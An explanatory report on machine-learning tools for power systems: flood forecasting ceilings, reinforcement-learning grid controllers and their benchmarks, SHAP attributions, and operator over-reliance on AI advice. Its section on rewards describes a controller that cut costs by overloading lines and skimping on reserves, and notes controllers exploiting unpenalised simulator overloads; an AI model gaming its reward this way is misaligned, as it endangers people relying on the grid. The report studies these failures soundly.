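Suppose a reservoir with a catchment of 1,000 square kilometres has room for 30 million cubic metres of water, and the river below the dam can carry about 35 million a day without flooding. A storm tomorrow will bring 90 million cubic metres, or 90 millimetres across the catchment, but the LSTM's forecast goes no higher than 60 million.

With the correct forecast, the operator would have to release 60 million cubic metres over the two days. Releasing 30 million today and 30 million tomorrow would keep the river within its banks. With the forecast of 60 million, releasing 30 million appears to be enough, and all of it can wait until tomorrow. Waiting is attractive because the storm might miss, and releasing water faster than the turbines can take it wastes energy. If the dam has a drop of 100 metres, 30 million cubic metres can generate about 7,400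 megawatt-hours, much of which would be lost.

The next day, the gauges show that the forecast was too low, but the operator has already lost a day of safe releases. The reservoir can hold only 30 of the 90 million cubic metres, so 60 million must go downstream in one day, far more than the river can carry. The dam may be in no danger, since engineers design spillways for extreme floods, but the people living below it are at risk.

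An operator could reduce this risk by comparing each forecast with the network's ceiling. If a network that has never gone above 60 forecasts 55, the actual value may be 55 or 150, and a conventional or hybrid model would be a good fallback. Adding a fixed margin to every forecast would be simpler but would waste water in ordinary storms.

A *learned release policy* chooses how much water to release from the reservoir's level, the season and the expected inflow. A company can train it to copy past operators or to score well in a simulation. Either way, droughts are as hard for it to handle as floods. Suppose a reservoir holds 500 million cubic metres, releases 400 million a year and receives only 200 million in a dry year. After one dry year it still holds 300 million. If the records contain no longer drought, the policy has not been trained on any lower level, but if the drought continued,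 the reservoir would be empty halfway through the third year. Training the policy to maximise average energy would have done little to make it save water.

A useful test would therefore run the policy through a long drought and a record flood that were not in its training data, and measure water shortages and downstream flooding separately from average energy. The inflows for the flood should come from measurements or a physical model. If an LSTM generates them, no test flood can exceed the largest inflow that network can predict, so the policy will pass without being tested on larger floods.

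## Controllers trained by trial and error in a simulator

Training a reservoir's release policy to score well in a simulation is an example of *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Researchers have applied this method to transmission grids, mostly to relieve overloaded lines. Unlike a forecasting error, which doesn't affect the weather or the demand, a controller's error changes the grid it must manage at the next step.

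### How a controller learns to switch lines

Operators can relieve an overloaded line by paying power plants to change their output. They can also use *topology control*, which means switching lines or rearranging the connections inside a substation so that power takes other paths. A substation usually has two busbars, heavy conductors that lines, power plants and customers connect to. If the operator divides these connections between the two busbars and separates the busbars from each other, the substation becomes two nodes of the grid.

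Switching costs almost nothing, but the number of options can be very large. A substation with $n$ connections and two busbars has $2^{n-1}$ possible arrangements, which is 64 for seven connections and more than 65,000 for seventeen. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) points out that even a small test grid can have a large set of possible actions.

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, worked with several grid operators to build a standard set of training and test tasks. A simulated *episode* covers a month in five-minute steps. Each step has four parts:

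1. The simulator passes the controller the *state* of the grid, including the loading of every line, the output of every plant, the demand and the switch positions.
2. The controller's *policy*, usually a neural network, gives each available *action* a probability, and the controller picks one. Doing nothing is also an action.
3. The simulator calculates the new power flows and disconnects any line that has been overloaded for more than two steps.
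4. The controller receives a *reward*. In RL2Grid this is a weighted sum of three terms, for keeping the grid running, for spare capacity on the lines and for low cost.

The episode ends early if some demand goes unmet or part of the grid splits off. Training then adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. Over many episodes, it searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total

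$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Bigr]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. With a common choice of 0.99, a reward one day (288 steps) away counts for only about 6% as much as an immediate one. Training therefore puts little weight on trouble that an action will cause the following evening.

### How one switch can start a cascade

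In an invented example, two power plants feed 240 and 360 megawatts into a substation outside a city, and lines A, B and C carry the power into the city. Line A has half the impedance (opposition to alternating current) of B or C, so it carries half of the power, which is 15% more than it can safely carry.

| Action | Line A (limit 260 MW) | Line B (limit 200 MW) | Line C (limit 320 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
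| None | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Disconnect line A | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Split the substation | 240 | 180 | 180 |

Splitting the substation puts the smaller plant and line A on one busbar, and the larger plant and the remaining two lines on the other. Every line is then within its limit.

Disconnecting line A also ends the overload on A, and a reward that counted only that line would score the action as a success. But line B is now 50% over its limit. When the protection equipment disconnects B, all 600 megawatts move to C, which can carry only 320. C trips too, and the city loses its supply.

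The side effects are harder to foresee on a larger grid. In *MARL2GRID-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) divided simulated grids into zones and assigned a learned controller to each. On the grid with 118 substations, actions that relieved lines in one zone often overloaded distant lines, a problem that did not appear on the grid with 14.

### The competitions of 2019 to 2023

Much of the research grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions organised by the French grid operator RTE and its partners. The organisers tested competitors' controllers on simulated grids. The 2019 grid had only 20 lines. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) concluded that learned controllers were feasible but still far from optimal.

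*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the larger competition held in late 2020, with more than 300 participants. Each controller had to run a grid through 24 separate weeks. An immediate blackout scored −100, and lasting only as long as a controller that did nothing scored 0. Finishing the week scored 80, with up to 20 more points for reducing operating costs. In one track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The other track varied the share of renewable energy.

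A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. No team earned any of the points awarded for lowering costs. The runner-up in the renewables track used no machine learning; it scored 49.32 by simulating about 200 preselected switching actions. Every controller in the top ten of either track simulated its candidate actions before choosing one, so the learned controllers' scores partly reflect a physics calculation.

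In the track with the opponent, there were nine weeks out of 24 that none of the leading controllers could finish. Most of these were in winter, when demand was high. Marot and colleagues later judged that a controller could have survived four of the nine by switching alone and three more by also changing the output of power plants. The other two looked nearly impossible. In the renewables track, the seven unfinished weeks all had renewable shares of 27% or 32%, and 32% is just outside the range of the training data.

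The winning controller's performance was uneven, as one December week shows. After the opponent disconnected a major line, the controller kept the grid running for four hours with 20 actions, some of them in sequences too long for people to analyse easily. It then failed after another disconnection, which the organisers thought a human could most probably have handled. That judgement is not quite consistent with their listing of this week as one of the two that were nearly impossible.

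*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) describes the later winners. The 2022 winner used *tree search*, which tries out sequences of actions in a simulator before choosing the next one. The 2023 winners combined reinforcement learning with hand-written rules. Systems without reinforcement learning also took several top-three places over the years. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) cautioned that competitors had often tailored their methods partly to a particular contest, so a high rank is weak evidence of how a controller would perform on another grid.

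### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks usually report the *survival rate*, the average share of an episode that passes before a blackout. Unless another method is named, the results in the table are for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

| Benchmark and task | Without learning | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
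| Zetto and colleagues, 14 substations, switching | 10.5% (doing nothing) | 40% to 92%, depending on the version; 98% with tree search |
| MARL2GRID-TR, 14 substations, switching | 18% (doing nothing) | 38% with one controller, 79% with several |
| RL2Grid, 14 substations, switching | Not given | 74% alone, 99% with a simple rule |
| RL2Grid, 36 substations, switching | Not given | 6% alone, 29% with simple rules |
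| RL2Grid, 118 substations, switching | Not given | 4% to 7% alone, 18% to 28% with simple rules |
| MARL2GRID-TR, 118 substations, changing plant output | 29% (doing nothing), 34% (reconnecting lines) | 67% |

The rule that raised RL2Grid's score from 74% to 99% was to do nothing while every line was below 95% of its limit. Another rule, which returned the substations to their original layout once the danger had passed, worked better on the larger grids. However, a survival rate of 28% means that the grid blacked out after about eight days on average. This suggests that success on a grid with 14 substations is a poor guide to success on one with 118. The survival rate doesn't predict how often a real grid would fail, because the designers made the scenarios difficult and real operators have more tools.

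Severe errors are still possible at 98%. The best controller that Zetto and colleagues tested fell an average of 127 steps short of a full 28-day episode. If each blackout came halfway through an episode, about three in every hundred episodes ended in a blackout. The published figure is the average of each run's best result during training, so it is probably somewhat optimistic.

A version of the search without learned guidance reached about 90%. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the search and the physical rules may contribute more to the performance than reinforcement learning does. If so, an operator could get much of the benefit from a method whose steps are easier to check, although the search has only worked this well on a very small grid.

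### Rewards that leave something out

In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a PPO controller to decide which of 54 power plants to run on a simulated 118-bus grid. Its only reward was for lower operating cost. The controller ran the grid for £1.58 million a day, compared with £2.89 million for a simple rule that starts the cheapest plants first until they cover demand plus a 5% reserve. But it overloaded lines in 36% of evaluations and ran short of reserves in 7%. Much of the apparent saving may therefore have come from not running plants the grid needed.

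Adding more goals to the reward can also make a controller perform worse. Zetto and colleagues trained the same tree search with several rewards. A reward of 1 for every step the grid stayed up gave the 98% survival rate, while a weighted mixture of operating cost, overloads, spare capacity and closeness to the original layout gave only 56%. The researchers think the extra goals conflicted with survival. For example, a penalty for departing from the original layout discourages unusual arrangements that might save the grid.

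These two results are more consistent than they seem. Zetto and colleagues used a simulator in which a lasting overload disconnects the line and can end the episode, so a reward for survival indirectly discourages overloads. The cost reward in PowerZooJax did not reflect line limits, even indirectly. A designer who chooses a simple reward therefore has to check that every outcome the operator wants to avoid would lower that reward.

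### Rare outages and an imperfect simulator

Simulated training can cover far more time than any operator's records. The tree search needed about 40 million steps, or 380 years of simulated operation. But a combination of failures that occurs once a century would come up only about four times in that period, and only if the simulator's designers had included it.

Marot and colleagues compared controllers from two contests held in 2020, which differed only in whether an opponent disconnected lines. A controller from the contest without an opponent scored 58 there but only 19 when an opponent was added. Three controllers from the other contest scored between 45 and 61 against the opponent, and they also outscored the first controller when there was no opponent. Training on outages probably explains much of the difference, but these three may also have been better in other ways.

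*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports a similar weakness on a 14-bus grid. A PPO controller with no safety filter lasted an average of 164 of 200 possible steps in normal conditions, but no more than about 50 after a forced line outage. These averages come from only 30 and 20 episodes, respectively.

A controller can also learn things that are true only in the simulator. In RL2Grid, a line can be overloaded for two steps, or ten minutes, before it disconnects. A controller rewarded only for keeping the grid running could learn that this overload has no penalty, whereas real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. The simulator also lets every piece of equipment connect to either busbar, which real substations do not always allow. Engineers still disagree about how often they can operate a switch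 without wearing it out.

The simulator behind both RL2Grid and MARL2GRID-TR also simplifies the physics. It calculates steady power flows every five minutes, and omits the fast disturbances between those steps and the detailed behaviour of protection equipment and of the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. A switching action could therefore look safe in the simulator and still trigger a protective relay in practice. The N−1 criterion also requires testing every possible single failure after each action, which the benchmarks do not do. The split substation in the example above would fail that test because, if line B tripped, the larger plant's 360 megawatts would all flow through C, which can carry only 320.

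Small errors in the simulator's data can also matter. After the split, B and C share the larger plant's output equally because they have the same impedance in the simulator. If the true impedance of B were a quarter lower, B would carry 206 megawatts, above its limit of 200. The controller could not have learned this in training, because the action worked every time.

### Late, missing and slightly wrong readings

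During training in a simulator, a controller usually receives complete and current measurements. In a control room, the reading for line A might still show 300 megawatts several minutes after the split has reduced the flow to 240. A controller using the old reading could disconnect the line as if the split had failed. This would cut off the smaller plant and leave the city 240 megawatts short.

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) tested how learned controllers respond to small errors in the readings. The paper mainly studied attacks, but noted that the same errors could represent the worst case of measurement noise. The table shows average scores for controlling voltages on a 39-bus grid, with scores closer to zero being better. The learned controller used reinforcement learning, and the conventional one planned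 its actions with an approximate physical model.

| Readings | Learned controller | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1.42 | −1.41 |
| Small random errors | −2.22 | −1.55 |
| Errors of the same size, chosen to do the most harm | −8.21 | −2.44 |

With correct readings, the two controllers were almost equal, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. Accidental errors will seldom be the most harmful ones possible, so the result for random errors is a better guide to everyday noise. But a stale or missing reading can be wrong by much more than the few per cent in this experiment. The results also varied a lot, and random errors even improved the average score of another learned controller on the same grid, from −2.91 to −1.72.

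### When a controller shapes its own training data

A controller in service also changes the records that engineers may later use to retrain it. Chen and colleagues observed that safety-critical processes used to run in much the same way each time. The outcome of one run can now influence what an adaptive controller does in the next, often without anyone reviewing the change.

Suppose the controller in the example above splits the substation whenever line A reaches 95% of its limit. After a year, the records contain no case in which A went above 95% and the substation stayed whole. A model retrained on those records can't learn what would have happened without the split. It might learn that A never overloads, however high the demand, and stop splitting the substation.

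Statisticians can partly correct for this by reweighting the records. To estimate the average reward of a new policy $\pi$ for single decisions from data collected under an old policy $\mu$, they calculate

$$\hat{V}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i$$

where $a_i$ is the action that the old policy took in state $s_i$, and $r_i$ is the reward that followed. If the old controller left the substation whole in 1% of such cases, each of those records has to stand for 100. If it never did so, there is nothing to reweight.

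A controller can avoid a simulator's errors by learning directly from past operation. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a survey, describes one for local distribution networks that Gao and colleagues trained in 2020 on a fixed set of historical records. Such a controller has no direct evidence about actions that the operators never took. Trying those actions on a live grid would supply the evidence but could cause the failures that the operator wants to avoid. A safer option is to log which actions came from the controller and use a simulator to estimate what would have happened without them.

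### Constraints that hold only on average

Chen and colleagues argued in 2021 that research on machine learning for power systems had concentrated on "application practicability" and paid little attention to safety. They noted that the controller only receives a penalty for a blackout during training, and that nothing provably prevents one after training. They contrasted this with conventional control and optimisation, which have better-established ways of handling uncertainty and safety limits.

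Their criticism was somewhat too broad even then, since the 2020 competition had a track devoted to line failures. Their evidence on switching was also weak, because the controller they trained for that task lasted only about 18 steps on average even with correct readings. But the lack of guarantees was a real problem, and later researchers have tried to address it with *constrained* reinforcement learning.

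The simplest way to include a limit is to subtract a fixed penalty for each violation. If an overload costs £10,000 in the reward and saves £15,000 in fuel, though, the best policy is to overload the line. Constrained learning instead sets an allowed level of violations and adjusts the penalty during training:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Bigl[J(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda_i\bigl(C_i(\pi)-d_i\bigr)\Bigr]$$

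Here $C_i(\pi)$ is the expected total of violation $i$ over an episode, $d_i$ is the allowed total and $\lambda_i$ is the penalty. The penalty rises while violations exceed the allowed total and shrinks once they fall below it, so the main reward again carries more weight in training.

In tests by Pan and colleagues, this method eliminated reserve shortfalls and reduced the share of evaluations with overloaded lines from 36% to 6%. The cost rose to £3.50 million a day, 21% more than under the simple rule that starts the cheapest plants first. The protection weakened in conditions harder than those in training. The overload rate was 16% when the researchers cut the lines' limits to 85% of normal, and 9% when they instead raised demand by 15%. The unconstrained controller's rates in the same two tests were 49% and 41%.

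Constrained learning has worked less well for switching. In RL2Grid, the constrained controllers overloaded lines even more than the unconstrained ones, probably because the task had become too hard to learn. In MARL2GRID-TR, the constrained controllers survived for between 1% and 19% of an episode, compared with 18% for doing nothing. Some of them had few violations in total, but a controller that blacks out the grid early in an episode can also have a low total because it has little time to overload lines.

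A controller can meet its constraint and still leave the grid unprotected, because the constraint applies to an average. Suppose the limit is an average of ten overloads a month, with each five-minute step that a line is overloaded counting as one. Two controllers could both average ten and meet this limit. One causes ten brief overloads every month, on ten different lines. The other causes none for 99 months and 1,000 in the hundredth, when a cascade takes down the grid.

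RL2Grid sets the allowed total of violations to zero for unmet demand and for parts of the grid splitting off. Violations can't be negative, so an average of exactly zero would mean that none occurred in any possible simulated episode. But training can only estimate the average from a limited number of episodes, and it raises the penalty only after a violation has occurred. A controller that meets the constraint in every training episode may still violate it during an outage that was not among them.

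Researchers now pay much more attention to safety than Chen and colleagues found in 2021, and benchmarks commonly report violations separately from reward. But Chen and colleagues' more important point is still true, because none of these constrained controllers has been proven to stay within the grid's limits.

### From simulation to the control room

All the survival rates and overload rates above come from simulations. A stronger test is *shadow operation*, in which the controller receives live measurements and staff record its choices without carrying them out. This would expose late readings and unrealistic switching options. But it can't fully test a sequence of actions, because the real grid follows the operator's decisions. After the first disagreement, the controller no longer faces the consequences of its own choices. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues list shadow operation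 among the checks that should come before wider use.

Some control rooms already use tools that recommend switching actions, but most of the evidence concerns methods other than trial-and-error training. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found these topology tools partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but only in test environments or as limited control-room support. Only a handful of operators had begun to use machine learning for the task, and NESO found no tool that could handle thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale.

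One of the better-documented tools, used by the Dutch operator TenneT, recommends switching actions to relieve congestion expected later the same day or the next (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*). It relies on optimisation, not reinforcement learning, and *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* describes its role as assistance, so the operator still decides. Its use shows demand for automated advice on switching, but does not show how safe a learned controller would be.

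Switzerland's transmission operator has gone further in a different task. Swissgrid (2026) describes an AI tool that decides how much balancing energy the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them "fully automatically", while operators regularly check the results. This is live closed-loop control, which conventional controllers have used to balance grids for decades, so only the use of AI is unusual. But the "AI tool" may not use reinforcement learning, and choosing among offers is a much narrower task than rearranging the grid. A poor choice could waste money or leave supply and demand out of balance, but it wouldn't disconnect a line.

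## Why a severe error is hard to explain and hard for an operator to catch

When a learned model makes a severe error, engineers have to find the cause before they can fix it. If an operator approved the output, they also have to find out why the operator missed the error. Both tasks are harder than with conventional software because nobody wrote down the rules that a learned model follows.

### Three questions about one wrong forecast

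In the earlier extrapolation example, a model made of decision trees forecast 47,000 megawatts for an evening at 0 °F, and demand reached 55,000. Asking why could mean any of three things:

- Which inputs moved this forecast? The low temperature pushed it far above that of an average evening.
- What rule did the model learn? Demand rises as the temperature falls, then levels off below about 15 °F.
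- Which training data taught it that rule? The records contained no evening colder than 15 °F.

An operator who knows that the cold raised the forecast may be falsely reassured, because the fault is visible only in the rule the model learned. Fixing it requires knowing what the training data lacked.

Engineers can print out every weight in a neural network, but the printout answers none of these questions. The size of a single weight has no fixed meaning. Suppose a unit replaces negative sums with zero. Multiplying everything that enters the unit by 10 and dividing the weight on its output by 10 changes nothing:

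$$w\cdot\max(0,\;ax+b)=\frac{w}{10}\cdot\max(0,\;10ax+10b)$$

Two networks can have very different weights and make identical forecasts. An input's effect depends on which units are active, which changes from hour to hour. Training also leaves no record of which examples produced which weight adjustments.

The direct way to trace an error to the training data is to retrain the model without a suspect record $i$ and compare the two forecasts for the same conditions $x$:

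$$\Delta_i=f_{D}(x)-f_{D\setminus i}(x)$$

Here $f_D$ is the model trained on all the data and $f_{D\setminus i}$ is the model trained without that record. Testing every hour in three years of data would take 26,280 retrainings, so researchers usually approximate the result. Testing records one at a time can also miss the cause. If a meter repeated the same wrong reading for 200 hours, removing one of those hours changes almost nothing because the other 199 remain. Deleting records also can't identify data missing from the training set, such as the cold evening.

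### What investigators need after an incident

Investigators first need to reproduce the error. They can do this only if the company saved the exact version of the model and its software, the inputs as they arrived, the output, and what the operator saw and did. Downloading the inputs again may not work, because data providers sometimes overwrite old figures, as in the archive that Alfalah studied.

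Investigators then run the saved model on the saved inputs. If the error does not recur, the records are missing something that affected the output, such as a manual adjustment or an unrecorded software update. If it recurs, they can replace the inputs with corrected values, one at a time and then together. If correcting one temperature reading removes most of the error, the sensor is the likely cause. If the error remains when every input is correct, they should examine the model and its training data, and retrain the model without the suspect records.

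Saving the models takes little storage. Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, compared the sizes of eight kinds of forecasting model, and the largest took up 37 megabytes. Saving a copy of that model every day for a year would take less than 14 gigabytes. Saved copies matter most for software that retrains itself, because the version that made the error may otherwise be gone a day later.

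*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reviewers need a record of what a system actually did, so a list of predictions is not enough for a learned controller. Air-traffic control systems log every action that human controllers take, including their voice communications with pilots and supervisors, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). For grid studies run by AI agents, *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) recommends keeping the material from every stage so that experts can find where an error began. Most utilities probably keep far less, judging by the expert comments that Wilden reported.

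### How Shapley attribution works

An *attribution method* divides responsibility for one model output among the inputs. The most common one in energy research uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members that comes from game theory. Researchers usually compute them with software called SHAP.

Suppose a model forecasts a town's heating demand from temperature and wind. Its average forecast, the baseline, is 100 megawatts. It forecasts 120 with only today's temperature filled in, 110 with only today's wind, and 140 with both. The method has to divide the extra 40 megawatts between the two inputs, and each input's share depends on which is filled in first.

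| Order | Temperature adds | Wind adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, then wind | 20 | 20 |
| Wind, then temperature | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

The Shapley values are the averages, so temperature gets 25 megawatts and wind gets 15. Together the two inputs add 10 megawatts more than the sum of their separate effects, because wind matters more on a cold day. The method splits that 10 equally between them.

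For a model with $M$ inputs, the value of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\Bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\Bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $j$, and $v(S)$ is the forecast when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $j$. The solar model that Khan and colleagues explained had 21 inputs, which gives more than two million groups. SHAP has a fast exact method for decision trees and uses approximations for most other models.

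A model can't run with an input missing, so the software replaces it with values from a set of background records and averages the results. This step causes several of the method's weaknesses.

### Where attributions mislead

Inputs that rise and fall together are a common problem. Khan and colleagues forecast the output of a small solar plant in Porto a day ahead. The second most important input was the sunshine expected under a cloudless sky, with an average contribution of 0.55 kilowatts, while the sun's height above the horizon contributed only 0.12. They then retrained the model without four overlapping inputs, including the cloudless-sky figure. Its typical error rose only from 11.79% to 11.85% of the plant's capacity, but the contribution of the sun's height rose to 0.76 kilowatts, making it the second most important input.

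Both inputs indicate how much sun is possible at a given hour, so the model can use either. An engineer who took the original ranking as a fact about solar plants would have dismissed the sun's height as unimportant. Crediting related inputs as a group can help, and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) proposes a method of this kind. Filling the gaps can also create impossible conditions, such as midday sunshine with the sun below the horizon. The model has no training data for these conditions, but its output for them still counts towards the average.

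The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the town's typical January evening is 150 megawatts, explaining the forecast of 140 against that baseline gives contributions that add up to −10 instead of +40. Both explanations are correct, but the +40 explains why the forecast is above the yearly average, and the −10 explains why it is low for January. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) uses 500 background records spread across seasons and temperatures, which is sensible for describing the model over a whole year, but an operator in a cold snap may need a winter baseline.

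Letzgus and Müller (2023), in *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models*, tested baselines by altering turbine data to mimic a rotor that was not facing the wind, so they knew how much power the fault took away. Attributions measured from the usual baseline, the average of the training data, got the size of the loss wrong. Attributions measured from normal conditions at the same wind speed, with the rotor facing the wind, were much more accurate.

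Different methods can also disagree about how much an input matters, since an input can move a forecast a lot without making it much more accurate. *Permutation importance* shuffles the values of one input and measures how much the model's error grows. In the Porto study, it gave the same top three inputs as SHAP. But according to SHAP, the time of year moved the forecast by an average of 0.28 kilowatts, while shuffling it raised the error by only 0.06.

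Another popular method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for inputs with small random changes, so two runs can give different explanations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME, but *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found both highly unstable on a neural network and excluded them from its main analysis. The latter's examples included lending data, so the scores may not carry over to power systems. Khan and colleagues retrained their model on five different periods and got almost the same ranking each time, but their rankings were averages over 3,609 hours. An average can stay steady even if the explanations for single hours vary, and an incident investigation usually concerns only a few hours.

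Even a perfect attribution explains the model's output, not its error. Suppose the average evening demand is 38,000 megawatts. For the forecast of 47,000 at 0 °F, the method might attribute the extra 9,000 megawatts to the cold. That would be true of the model and look reasonable, but nothing in the attribution would show that the cold should have added 17,000. Letzgus and Müller also warn that explanations are more trustworthy where the model's error is small, so they are least trustworthy when the error is severe.

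### Explanations that exposed a bad rule

Attributions have been more useful for checking models before they go into service. In a well-known example from image recognition, a model identified horses almost perfectly by relying on a copyright tag that appeared in many of the horse pictures. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which retells the story, notes that this could not be seen from the accuracy score. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used explanation methods to find similar shortcuts in models that learn without labels, as many anomaly detectors do. A turbine monitor could learn such a shortcut from the zeros that some wind farms substitute for missing values.

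Letzgus and Müller looked for bad rules in models that predict a wind turbine's output from wind speed, air density and turbulence. They calculated attributions for each model and for a simple physical formula, then measured how closely the two sets of attributions agreed. To imitate unfamiliar conditions, they trained models on as little as two weeks of data and tested them on a full year.

For models trained on up to three months of data, the validation error was a poor guide to the error over the test year, with an average correlation of only 0.26. Agreement with physics was a better guide. Its correlation with the test error was −0.63, so models that agreed more closely with physics tended to have smaller errors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to validation because the validation records came from the same weeks as the training records and so contained the same weather. But a company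 with a new turbine has no other weeks to use, so the physical check would be valuable in that case.

Even with a full year of data, identical networks learned noticeably different rules when training started from different random numbers. On one turbine, the network with the smallest test error matched the physics poorly. Changes to the training brought some networks much closer to the physics while raising the error by less than 2%. Letzgus (2022) had already warned in *XAI for transparent wind turbine power curve models* that pursuing better test scores with ever larger models could lead to physically implausible rules.

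The same method can find faults in the turbine itself. In one February reading, a turbine was producing about 40 kilowatts more than expected for the wind speed, so it appeared healthy. The attributions showed that it was losing power because it was not facing the wind, and that favourable weather was offsetting the loss.

This kind of check needs a physical formula to compare against. Engineers have one for a wind turbine, but no equally good formula describes how millions of people use electricity on a cold holiday. Without one, engineers have to judge whether an explanation looks plausible, which is a weaker test. *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP* (2026), for example, reports that the explanations of a wind forecasting model matched real-world dynamics well. Even so, a model can depend on the right inputs and still respond wrongly to extreme values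 of them.

### Models that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation. A small decision tree is a short list of questions with a forecast at the end of each path. An *additive model* gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y}=b+f_1(\text{temperature})+f_2(\text{hour})+f_3(\text{wind})$$

An engineer can plot an additive model's temperature curve, see that it goes flat below 15 °F, and correct it before winter. But the model ignores the combined effects of its inputs. In the heating example, an additive model that was right about temperature alone and wind alone would forecast 130 megawatts instead of 140. Adding a joint term for temperature and wind would fix this, but a model with dozens of such terms is no longer easy to read.

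The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. The solar and wind studies above give some idea of how much accuracy would be lost by doing so. The table compares simpler models with the most accurate model in each study, which was a neural network in both.

| Task | Simpler model | Its error | Neural network's error | Increase |
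|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar forecast | Linear formula with 21 inputs | 12.32% of capacity | 11.61% | 6% |
| Solar forecast | Single decision tree | 12.99% | 11.61% | 12% |
| Solar forecast | Linear formula with forecast sunshine only | 14.10% | 11.61% | 21% |
| Wind turbine output | Straight-line formulas for six ranges of wind speed | 36.6 kW | 33.6 kW | 9% |

The 6% figure understates the loss of accuracy from using a readable formula. With 21 overlapping inputs, a linear formula can give one measure of sunshine a large positive weight and another a large negative one, and neither weight means much by itself. Anyone can understand the formula with one input, but its error is 21% larger. A carefully built additive model might do better than either, but neither study tested one.

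These errors are also averages, and a readable model could do better or worse in a severe freeze. In the wind study, the straight-line formulas agreed with the physics more closely, on average, than the other learned models on three of the four turbines. That is some evidence that they would do better in unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't guarantee small errors there.

Many engineers would reply, with good reason, that thorough testing matters more than explanation. The holiday reduction that ERCOT's software applied twice was a rule anyone could have understood, and a test on past holidays would have caught the duplication. Hydrologists found the upper limit on a network's river forecasts partly by feeding it more and more rain, which didn't require interpreting its weights. Where engineers can calculate mathematical bounds on a model's output, they need even less interpretation.

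But engineers can only test conditions they think of. Attributions can suggest which conditions to try. If a demand model turns out to depend heavily on one weather station, engineers can test it with a wrong reading from that station. The Dutch measurement institute VSL and its partners are developing a testing framework for grid software that covers explanation methods, data quality and robustness. They found that the traditional approach of verifying software once is insufficient.

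### What people do with a wrong recommendation

An operator who has to decide whether to approve a recommendation faces the same difficulty with much less time. They can err by accepting bad advice (over-reliance) or rejecting good advice (under-reliance).

Explanations can make over-reliance on an AI worse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. People working with the AI were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only its answer and its confidence.

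The effort of checking can also keep an operator from catching an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. In a control room, accepting a recommendation may take one click, while checking it means setting up a simulation.

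Trained operators would probably do better than these volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of over-reliance on AI and four without. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work. A few of the nine also used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker over-reliance than the rest. The survey suggests that many participants in the remaining studies had little reason to check the AI's advice carefully.

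There is little direct evidence from grid control rooms, where AI advice is still new. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested TenneT's tool for recommending switching actions. All eight senior operators who use it took part. They scored 90 out of 100 for completing a set of tasks and 69 for trust in AI. Three also rated their workload, which came out at about zero, but the researchers had picked two of the three for doing best on the tasks.

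The tool gives operators several options, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This is a sensible way to try to reduce over-reliance. But Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test included no poor recommendations, so it can't show whether operators would catch one. A larger European project, AI4REALNET, has since defined 12 test scenarios, with simulated failures and ways to measure trust and workload, according to the EU research database CORDIS.

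Experts can also help by judging when a model is likely to be wrong. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory studied a model trained on data from the eastern US grid. Its article *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) reports that experts' confidence ratings predicted the model's behaviour in ways that the model's own confidence score could not. The article doesn't report the size of the improvement or whether the experts worked under time pressure.

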